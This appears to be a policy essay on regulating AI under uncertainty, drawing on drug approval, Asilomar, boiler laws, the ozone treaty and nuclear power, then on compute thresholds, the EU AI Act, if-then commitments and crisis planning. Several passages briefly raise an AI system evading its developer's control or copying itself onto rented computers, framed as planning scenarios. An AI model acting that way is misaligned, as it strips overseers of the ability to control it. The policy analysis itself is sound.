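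Patients who die waiting for a drug are harder to identify than patients killed by one, and estimates of their number depend on assumptions about what would have happened if the drug had been available. The pharmacologist William Wardell, who popularised the term "drug lag", calculated that practolol, a heart drug already used in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s. In 1981 the FDA approved timolol, a related drug without that problem, for heart attack survivors. The wait spared Americans practolol's side effects, but it probably also led to thousands of deaths, since other drugs of the same kind had been available for years.

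Some of the delay arose because the FDA had too few people to read applications, and had little to do with how much evidence it wanted. From 1992 companies paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and approvals became much faster. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster approvals had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of patients' lives, and that drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn as unsafe had lost at most 56,000. A government that requires proof before sale therefore has to pay for enough reviewers, or the delay will harm patients.

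### When rules came before the science

In some cases governments or scientists acted while the danger was still in doubt. Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* helps explain why this sometimes works. A society needs both knowledge of a risk and the means to control it, but strong control can partly make up for weak knowledge. A dozen organisations that use a technology and all want to avoid an accident can take precautions against dangers they only half understand. Officials need to know much more about where to intervene when millions of people use the technology in different ways.

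Recombinant DNA was strictly controlled when its risks were very poorly understood. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and insert it into bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and nobody could answer.

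Berg postponed the experiment, and in 1974 he and other leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest work. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most research could resume if each laboratory matched its precautions to the estimated danger, for example by using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in 1976.

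Evidence accumulated because the guidelines let most experiments go ahead. Researchers also tested the fears directly by putting DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The modified bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH began to relax the guidelines within a few years and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

Asilomar is a good model of rules that people can loosen, but Parson gives two reasons for caution. The scientists belonged to a small community and depended on public money, so NIH could enforce its guidelines by threatening to withhold grants. And nobody could quantify the danger beforehand. Nothing terrible happened, which could mean that the scientists managed a risk well, that they gambled and were lucky, or that there was never much danger.

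### Steamboat boilers

Steamboat boilers had been exploding since the 1810s, so the danger was obvious, but engineers disagreed about the cause. Some blamed careless crews or weak metal, and others thought water on hot iron gave off hydrogen, which exploded.

In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, set up a committee to investigate boiler explosions, and the federal government paid for its apparatus. The committee burst small boilers on purpose, found that a gradual build-up of steam pressure could cause a violent explosion, and rejected the theory that hydrogen was to blame. It published its results in 1836 and 1837 and proposed a law with specific safety requirements.

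Congress passed a much weaker law in 1838. It required inspectors to certify boilers, but it set no clear standard and let the boats' owners pay the inspectors. It also treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, which moved part of the burden of proof in a lawsuit to the owner. Explosions continued. A federal report in 1848 counted about 2,500 deaths since 1816.

A second law, in 1852, worked better. It limited the pressure in passenger boats' boilers, required inspectors to test each boiler with water at one and a half times that pressure, and made engineers and pilots obtain licences. Deaths from explosions fell in the following years, but in 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* exploded and more than 1,100 people died.

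Supporters of waiting can fairly point out that the law of 1852 rested on research, and that a law based on the hydrogen theory might have required the wrong precautions. But the useful knowledge came from a publicly funded inquiry, not just from more years of explosions, and Congress had most of it 15 years before it passed an adequate law. Physicists were still working out the basic theory of heat and steam in 1852. Inspectors did not need that theory, because a boiler that held at one and a half times its working pressure was reasonably likely to hold at its working pressure. Stanovsky and colleagues argue that AI safety tests do not support a similar inference.

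### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would rise into the upper atmosphere, release chlorine and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured any ozone loss. The ban was one of the few uses of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) to restrict an existing chemical.

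British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, researchers had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole, and some thought that winds or the solar cycle might explain it. It was also unclear how much ozone the rest of the world had lost. The treaty required countries to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century. Within weeks of the signing, research flights over Antarctica produced strong evidence that chlorine was causing the hole.

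The negotiators expected the science to change, so they required an expert review at least every four years. In 1990 governments replaced the halving with a full phase-out, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for richer countries. Scientists now expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066. Some of the replacement chemicals turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down too.

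The Montreal Protocol on CFCs is probably the strongest historical example for people who want to act before the evidence is complete, but it is weaker than it first appears. Chemists had identified a specific substance and mechanism 13 years earlier, and laboratory work had supported the basic chemistry. Bommasani and colleagues might well have judged that evidence sufficient. CFCs were also fairly easy to control, because a few companies made most of them and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes.

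Parson finds that most of the slowest and most bitter environmental disputes arose from newly discovered mechanisms like this one, in which something people thought harmless proves dangerous. By then companies depend on the product, and honest scientific doubt is hard to separate from self-interest. A new technology that does harm in a familiar way is usually easier to deal with, so AI-assisted fraud and hacking should be among the more manageable risks, because police and security engineers already know how the crimes work. An AI system that evades its developer's control would be much less familiar.

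### Nuclear power and the charge of over-regulation

The main uncertainty in nuclear power was the chance of a rare, severe accident. In the early decades, engineers could not calculate this reliably because reactors are so complicated, and there were too few accidents to learn much from. Regulators and companies therefore used several layers of protection, so that one failure would not lead to a disaster.

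Critics say that governments regulated nuclear power too strictly. Parson, who counts nuclear safety as a success, gives figures that support their case. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. Even the 1986 accident at Chernobyl, where the reactor's design was dangerous and its operators were reckless, killed about 35 people soon afterwards and may eventually cause some 4,000 deaths from cancer, though estimates vary widely. An environmental group estimated that pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed about 13,200 people in 2010 alone. If strict rules led utilities to burn coal when they would otherwise have built reactors, the rules may have caused far more deaths than they prevented.

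Precaution can also do harm during an accident. Parson reports that radiation from the 2011 Fukushima meltdowns is projected to cause approximately zero public deaths, while the evacuation killed about 50 ill and elderly people. Japanese officials later linked more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the hardships of the disaster and its aftermath, including long displacement.

But we would expect few deaths under good regulation as well as under excessive regulation. Some of the worst failures did little harm because the protective layers held. The evidence on cost is also mixed. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that American reactors became more expensive as companies built more of them. Over half of the increase from 1976 to 1987 came from things like supervising workers rather than from standard equipment.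 The cost of the containment building had more than doubled by 2017, and safety rules explain only part of that. Demand for electricity was also growing more slowly than utilities had forecast, interest rates were high, and orders for new reactors had nearly stopped before the Three Mile Island accident.

Regulation probably made nuclear power more expensive than it needed to be, and probably accounts for only some of the industry's decline. Parson himself allows that such systems may contain "too much precaution". The case is relevant to AI because decades of reassuring experience did not lead to the kind of relaxation that followed Asilomar. Molecular biologists could test their fears cheaply, and NIH could change its guidelines by itself. Nuclear regulators could not learn much about very rare accidents from a few hundred reactors, and a public that remembered Chernobyl was unlikely to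 reward them for loosening the rules.

### How hindsight distorts the record

Asbestos, thalidomide and CFCs are famous because they did so much damage. Someone who studies only such cases will find early warnings that people should have heeded. But officials at the time also received other warnings, many of which turned out to be wrong. Suppose 10 out of 100 warnings are right. A historian who studied only those ten disasters would conclude that governments should always act on warnings, but a government that acted on all 100 would have been wrong 90 times.

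Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to correct for this in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a 2013 collection from the European Environment Agency. They examined 88 alleged false alarms and judged only four to be clear examples of needless precaution. In many of the others, the risk was real or the science was still unsettled. This is useful evidence that critics exaggerate the number of false alarms. It does not show what share of all warnings were false, because nobody has a complete list of warnings. The collection was also sympathetic to early action from the start.

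Hindsight can also mislead in the other direction. People who remember that earlier fears about recombinant DNA did not come true may forget that the scientists took precautions. Drugs that regulators rejected leave hardly any record of the harm or good they would have done. It is easy to call the ozone negotiators wise because flights over Antarctica proved them right a few weeks later. If the flights had suggested that winds were the cause of the ozone loss, the same decision would probably appear in lists of regulatory panics.

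The comparison between TSCA and REACH is less prone to this problem, because it covers tens of thousands of chemicals that nobody selected for being harmful or harmless.

### Where AI differs

A solvent is the same substance in 2026 as it was in 1979, so a test that arrives decades late still provides useful information about the product on sale. A frontier model may be out of date within months. The EPA may take up to seven years over a chemical, from first selection to final rule, and regulators who took that long over each model would finish long after most people had stopped using it. Some of what they learned would apply to its successors, but nobody could be sure how much. Waiting therefore adds less to knowledge of AI than it did to knowledge of chemicals, unless researchers study something that lasts longer than a single model, such as how people use chatbots or which test methods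 predict real behaviour.

Evidence about AI can be quicker and cheaper to produce than evidence about drugs. A drug company needs years to recruit and follow patients, and it cannot ethically give them a dangerous dose. Testers can send a model thousands of requests in a day and repeat the tests after every update. Requiring tests before release would therefore delay an AI product much less than the 1962 law delayed medicines, at least for capabilities that testers know how to measure. But a drug company can test its product for a specific condition at a specific dose, while general-purpose AI has too many uses for its developer to define a test that narrowly.

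The means of control also differ. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, a concentration similar to that in CFCs and reactors. But those companies mostly use private money, so no funding agency can hold them to guidelines as NIH did with biologists. And once a developer publishes a trained network, anybody with suitable hardware can copy and run it. Parson foresaw the same problem in biology, where gene-editing kits were already on sale for about $200. He thought society could either intervene earlier, during research and development, or "assume it will all be fine". If it intervenes while knowledge is poor, he argues, the law should let officials tighten or loosen controls as they learn, and should leave more of those decisions to expert bodies. He accepts that this would give unelected experts more power and that people would have good reason to object.

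## Whether rules can keep pace with the technology

Parson's advice that officials should tighten or loosen controls as they learn is useful only if they can do so before the technology changes again. From August to October 2026, a small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

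The estimate is uncertain. METR's main measurement, based on an index that combines many tests, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the figure falls to 1.4 when the index includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the material "could accelerate other AI developers".

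METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI helping with the research, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop this from continuing over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Even if the pace merely held, a legislature that takes three years to pass a law would have to allow for about six years of change at the old rate.

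### How a compute threshold ages

Some legislators use the amount of computation that went into training a model to decide whether a law covers it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The table applies that rate to a capability that takes slightly more than 10^26 operations today.

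| When a developer trains the model | Operations needed | Above 10^26? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Just over 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | No | No |

The compute needed for the capability falls below the American threshold almost at once and below the European one after about 15 months, but the capability remains just as dangerous. The sixfold figure is an average across many kinds of test, so the compute needed for a particular skill, such as hacking, may fall faster or more slowly.

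Developers already train some leading models below the American threshold. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Most of Anthropic's new models therefore seem to fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model, though the strongest may still meet it by exceeding 10^26 operations. When backslashN pointed out the disclosure on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), another contributor replied that the Mythos and Fable models could well have used more than that.

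David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has the opposite complaint, that a compute threshold covers too many companies. He was criticising a bill Anthropic drafted that would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it would eventually take in "most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the leading models at around 10^27 operations, 100 times the threshold. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the gap is often much smaller, since a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is at less than ten times the threshold. But computing power is getting cheaper, so more small firms will reach any fixed threshold.

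Legislators have to decide what the threshold is for, because a fixed number will not work for long and the purpose determines whether to lower or raise it. If they want to cover every model that can do a certain kind of damage, they should keep lowering it as training becomes more efficient. Covering only the leading developers would instead require raising it as those developers use more computation.

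A compute threshold can still be useful as a first filter. Before training starts, there is no model to test, but a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use. Officials can check that figure against hardware records. Nearly every other company can ignore the law. The EU also treats its threshold as a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model is above the threshold but does not pose that risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does.

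A badly chosen number does little harm in a process rule, but it could matter a great deal in an international agreement to limit AI. Many proposed agreements rely on monitoring large computing clusters, and backslashN worries that developers may soon be able to build dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. That depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need, which nobody has established.

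Some researchers would replace compute with a measure closer to what a model can do. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each developer would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures but points out that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to do things like write code. Radar Digital reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss than GPT-4.5 but scored higher, 149 to 137. A limit on loss alone might also push developers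 towards more reinforcement learning, which could bring new safety problems. Any single number is likely to have a similar weakness, because developers can improve a model in ways that the number does not measure.

### The EU AI Act: failure or correction?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and based its rules on how AI would be used. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and impose strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. This approach suited software built for a single purpose. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the EU's institutions were still negotiating the Act, and it had no particular purpose by which they could classify it.

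Negotiators added a chapter on general-purpose models to the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to document them. Those whose models pose systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice sets out the details. Independent experts drafted it in less than a year, with comments from about 1,000 participants. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. The code is also much easier to revise than the Act.

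Most of the duties for high-risk AI would have applied from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force and postponed them to December 2027. The National Law Review reported that the new date is August 2028 for AI in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards for compliance were not ready. Some commentators also saw the influence of the Trump administration, according to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, and campaigners feared that the EU was giving up protections they had worked hard to win.

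The EU postponed its duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit, because they depended on detailed standards that committees were slow to agree on. Ignorance of AI is a poor explanation for the delay. Officials had understood these uses for years, and the chapter on general-purpose models took effect on time even though negotiators wrote it quickly about a technology they barely knew. People who think the EU legislated too early can still point out that its original proposal had no good place for ChatGPT. Firms that prepared for the August 2026 deadline also spent money sooner than they needed to.

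The amendment took about eight months from proposal to law, which is fast for the EU. It also added a ban on apps that use AI to make fake nude images of people, and the ban began to apply in December 2026. This looks like a useful correction, because legislators responded to a harm that had become plain. The postponement is harder to see that way, because the high-risk duties had never applied and nobody had evidence of how well they worked. The EU won't learn whether those duties need correcting until at least the end of 2027.

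### Making rules cheap to correct

David Collingridge thought that people would keep making mistakes about technology, so he wanted them to choose options that let them find and correct those mistakes cheaply. Genus and Stirling describe several ways he suggested to do this. A society can keep several options open instead of relying on one technology. It can also prefer systems that still work reasonably well when something goes wrong, and many small units over a few large ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure. A health service that followed this advice might buy AI from several developers and make sure its staff could work without it.

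In The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich make a similar argument about law. They agree that an early rule may have the wrong goal. They write that when steam trains were new, officials worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers. They also think waiting is a decision with its own consequences, much like letting a factory pollute for years before cleaning up. But they reject the idea that a government has only one chance to regulate AI, because it can pass a rule, collect evidence while the rule is in force, and then change it.

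This advice is sensible and addresses much of the worry about acting on limited evidence, but it is hard to get anyone to follow it. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser admit that agreement on a rule is often hard to reach and that institutions tend to prefer stability to revision. Congress took 40 years to rewrite the Toxic Substances Control Act, even though its own auditor had documented the law's faults. If legislators seldom return to a law, they have to provide for its revision when they first pass it.

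Legislators can keep rules up to date with a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless they renew it. The deadline is meant to make them look at the evidence, but a law can lapse for reasons that have little to do with whether it works. The US programme for protecting dangerous chemicals from terrorists expired in July 2023, days after the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it, because one senator's objection blocked a quick vote in the Senate. A sunset clause is therefore risky for a safety rule that people rely on, and better for a restriction that legislators adopt on weak evidence and might otherwise forget to remove.

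Legislators can also let an official body update part of a law. The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new Act, although the European Parliament or the member states' governments can object. In California an agency can only recommend such changes. An official body can usually act faster than a legislature, but fewer people watch what it does, so the companies it regulates may have more influence over it. The US Congress would have to define such a power carefully, because courts stopped deferring to agencies' own readings of unclear laws in 2024.

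Companies reasonably object to rules that keep changing. A firm that spends two years developing a product needs to know what the law will require when the product is ready, and a small firm may not be able to afford to redo its paperwork every year. Each revision also gives lobbyists another chance to weaken the rule. Governments can reduce the uncertainty by keeping the duties stable and changing only who has to meet them, on dates announced in advance. A developer can plan much more easily for a threshold that officials review every January than for a law that legislators might postpone six days before it applies.

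### Whether states should try different rules

Another way to learn which rules work is to let different governments try different ones. On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order to limit how far US states could do this. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal money for broadband. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override many state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

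Trump's order does not cancel any state law, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and California has since passed more AI laws.

Trump's main argument was that companies, especially start-ups, would find it hard to follow 50 sets of rules. That burden is real, but when one state makes a mistake, the others can avoid it. For example, SB 53's definition of an incident left out the Hugging Face hack, and the revised FRONTIER Act in Congress now deals with near misses. Colorado passed a law on discrimination by AI systems in 2024 and postponed it in 2025, before it took effect. If Congress had passed the same law, every state would have had to wait for Congress to change it.

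The case for letting states experiment is stronger for laws on particular uses of AI than for laws on how developers train frontier models. If a state adopts its own rule on AI in hiring, researchers can learn its effects by comparing the state's employers with those in a neighbouring state. But a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so it may follow the strictest state's training rule everywhere, which leaves researchers nothing to compare. For frontier models, the states' main contribution is to act sooner than Congress.

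### How if-then commitments work

An if-then commitment ties a safeguard to a capability instead of a date. Suppose a developer worries that its models will learn to break into well-defended networks without human help. It chooses tests that would reveal this ability and a score that would count as a warning. The score should be somewhat below the level it fears, partly because safeguards take time to prepare. The developer then lists the safeguards that will apply, such as tighter security and restricted access, and says who will decide whether a model has reached the score. It repeats the tests as it trains new models. If a model reaches the score, the safeguards must be in place before the developer goes any further.

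*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests as "tripwires rather than forecasts", so nobody has to predict when the model will reach the score. Like the blueprint that Bommasani and colleagues proposed, the method suits people who disagree about how likely a danger is, and governments can use it too.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. To reach it, the company must either have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two. For a doubling to count, it must be plausible that AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of it.

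On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. Two weeks earlier the company had warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and it later admitted that it had already been late to notice one.

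Without the word "expect", Anthropic might have acted too late or argued for months about whether it had to act. METR's main estimate of the speed-up was 1.9, with a confidence interval running from well below 2 to well above it, so it is unclear from this measurement whether the pace has doubled. An earlier Anthropic report, from August, put the speed-up below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded in November that Anthropic had now crossed it.

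A trigger that depends on expectations is hard for outsiders to check, which is a serious drawback. Anyone with access to a model can repeat a test, but a forecast may rest on private data about models that do not exist yet. Zinner notes that Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR saw some of the company's forecasts but could not publish them.

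The "then" half of the commitment is also less definite than the "if" half. It should settle the response in advance, but it has done so only in part. Anthropic plans to record critical activity in its AI development and use AI to look for threats from insiders, including its own models. It also plans more security research and more systematic checks of whether its models behave as intended. But after announcing that it had met the threshold, it said it was still "evaluating the implications". The most demanding measures in its policy appear only as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

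### Who controls the trigger

Another weakness of voluntary commitments is that the companies that make them can change them. In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that pausing would do little good if competitors carried on. OpenAI's policy, as revised in April 2025, lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. These may be honest responses to competition, but they weaken the commitments during a race between companies, when they would be most useful.

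A developer that must adopt expensive safeguards once its model reaches a certain score also has a reason not to test the model very hard. Mengesha and colleagues add that developers have published quite different thresholds and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. They want governments to make the thresholds more alike, verify them and enforce them.

Anthropic itself now proposes something closer to this. Instead of using one number, developers would combine tests of a finished model's capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring and AI's contribution to building its successors. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal work. METR's assessment suggests that such access is practical, because it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people only 11 weeks. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information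 in METR's report. An evaluator working under a law could at least show officials the unredacted evidence, even if the public saw only part of it.

If a law's triggers depend on a particular hacking test, that test may be outdated by the time the law takes effect. It would make more sense for legislators to specify who decides, what evidence developers must provide and what officials may order, and to leave the tests to a body that can update them. Legislators need to know far less about AI to write such a law than to choose the tests, but they must trust the body that chooses them. People who fear an overcautious regulator have reason to want a right of appeal.

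### Planning for a crisis without predicting it

Even well-designed triggers cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments also prepare for AI crises by asking what they would need to be able to do, without first deciding which crisis is likeliest. Defence planners have long worked this way. (Mengesha and colleagues call the things a government can do its "capabilities". The word "powers" avoids confusion with what AI models can do.)

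Britain's preparations for a pandemic are an example of how prediction can go wrong. Influenza was at the top of the government's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, and officials planned for it, but their plans did not allow for a disease like COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms. Britain's national security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an estimated likelihood below 1 in 100,000 years. That excludes much of what people fear from advanced AI, partly because nobody can estimate how likely it is.

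The proposed method starts with a collection of scenarios in four classes: AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, loss of control over an AI system, and the use of AI to concentrate power. To keep the collection from reflecting only the planners' existing worries, Mengesha and colleagues vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, which gives eight combinations for each class. An American planning exercise illustrates the problem, since 12 of its 15 scenarios involved terrorism and the resulting list of powers was skewed towards it.

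Planners then go through a list of powers, such as shutting down a model already in use. For each scenario, they ask whether the power would apply, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything else could replace it. They also rate how well it would work and how much harm it might do to others. The government can then choose the powers that help in many scenarios or those that matter only in the worst ones, depending on how cautious it wants to be.

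In a small trial, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 powers for responding to a crisis. Mobilising government institutions quickly and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule for choosing among the powers. The main exception was a rule that counted only powers able to stop the crisis outright, which favoured the ability to contain a model in use. In some scenarios where people lost control of an AI system, up to 12 of the 13 powers had no substitute, so lacking any one of them could ruin the response. Existing institutions seemed better prepared for biological attacks and cyberattacks.

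These results are preliminary because the research team did the rating itself, each power had at most two ratings, and different scenarios might change the ranking. The method is more convincing than the ranking. If an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, officials would need to know who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and whether it could legally order the computers' owner to switch them off. They can answer those questions without knowing how likely such an escape is or which company's model would escape, and most of the answers would still hold for next year's models.

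Crisis planning goes out of date slowly because it doesn't specify which models a company may build or release. It also covers much more than rules for developers, including staffing, emergency powers and agreements with other countries. A government that can respond quickly has less need to get its rules right the first time, if a quick response can still limit the damage.

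## Which mistakes can be undone: the cost of acting early and of acting late

Governments can't undo some mistakes, however quickly they respond. Nobody can recall a trained network once people have downloaded it, and repealing a bad rule doesn't bring back the products that companies abandoned because of it. Economists compare such mistakes using option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

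### Option value

Suppose a government can flood a valley to build a dam worth 60. If left alone, the valley will turn out to be worth either nothing or 100, with equal odds. A government that has to decide now should build, because 60 is more than the valley's average value of 50. But if it can learn the valley's value by waiting a few years, it can keep the valley if it is worth 100 and build the dam if it isn't. That gives an average of 80, which is 20 more than building now, so the government should wait unless the delay loses more than 20.

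Economists often call this idea quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. The idea comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and from the French economist Claude Henry, who published a similar argument the same year.

People who want early action on AI can use the argument for delaying irreversible steps to oppose letting the public download a powerful model. People who want to wait can use it to oppose a law that Congress might never repeal, and the OECD accepts that the costs of a policy may be irreversible too. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) relates the argument to the theory of business investment, in which a firm that could not get its money back may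 do better to wait until it knows more.

All these uses are legitimate, but "wait and learn" is ambiguous advice for a legislature. In the valley example, nothing happens until the government decides, whereas AI developers keep releasing models while legislators wait. Some of those releases are also irreversible.

### A worked example

Suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that if it is, it will do 100 units of harm unless someone acts. A government that waits until people notice the harm can avert some of it, but will be too late to avert a share r. The expected harm from waiting is then 0.1 × 100 × r, or 10r.

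A rule passed now costs 5 and averts all the harm. If AI then proves safe, the government can repeal the rule and avoid any further loss, but if it cannot, people lose another 15 in benefits. Since AI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, a permanent rule costs 5 + 0.9 × 15 = 18.5 on average.

The government could instead require developers to report what they know, at a cost of 0.5. Reports alone do not avert harm, but suppose they help officials notice it sooner, so that r falls from 1 to 0.2. The total cost is then 0.5 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.5.

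If r is 1, the reporting rule therefore costs the least, followed by the repealable rule at 5 and waiting at 10. Waiting costs less than the repealable rule when r is below 0.5. If r is 0.2 even without reports, because people would notice the harm in time, waiting is the best choice, at a cost of 2. The permanent rule is always the worst. Nobody knows whether a government will manage to repeal a rule, but if r is 1, passing one is better than waiting when the chance that it won't be repealed is below about 37 per cent.

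The 10 per cent probability is the most questionable number in the example. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that nobody has the data to estimate it. The next table gives the average costs for other probabilities, with r set to 1 except where developers have to report.

| Chance that AI is dangerous | Waiting | Reporting rule | Repealable rule | Permanent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.7 | 5 | 19.85 |
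| 10% | 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 18.5 |
| 30% | 30 | 6.5 | 5 | 15.5 |

The reporting rule is the best option if the probability of the danger is between about 0.6 and 22.5 per cent, so people who disagree widely about the danger could still agree on the rule. Above that range, a restriction is best. Even a permanent restriction is better than waiting if the probability is above about 17 per cent.

This depends on the reports being useful. If they reduced r only to 0.5, the reporting rule would cost 5.5, slightly more than the repealable restriction. California's reporting law did not cover the Hugging Face hack, so an official should not assume a large reduction.

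The example also leaves out the cost of responding once officials notice the harm, and it assumes that a restriction works perfectly. The figure of 100 is as disputed as the probability. Comparing averages also treats a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 as no worse than a certain loss of 10. That is reasonable for money lost to fraud, but Taleb and his colleagues would reject it for a catastrophe from which society could not recover.

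### How fast to adopt a technology that might be dangerous

Economists have built fuller models in which society learns over many years. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy where every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and if it does, some industries that have switched won't be able to go back. As years pass without a disaster, people grow more confident that there won't be one, so it makes sense for more industries to switch.

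In one numerical example, the chance of a disaster is 20 per cent at the start, the damage is one to five times an industry's output, and half the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it. Under the best policy, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent. Faster improvement slows adoption because a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong, and because delay matters less when more of the technology's total benefit lies in the distant future. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

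The 40-year figure depends on assumptions and is not a forecast. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20 per cent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters. They also assume that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so an industry gains little at first by switching.

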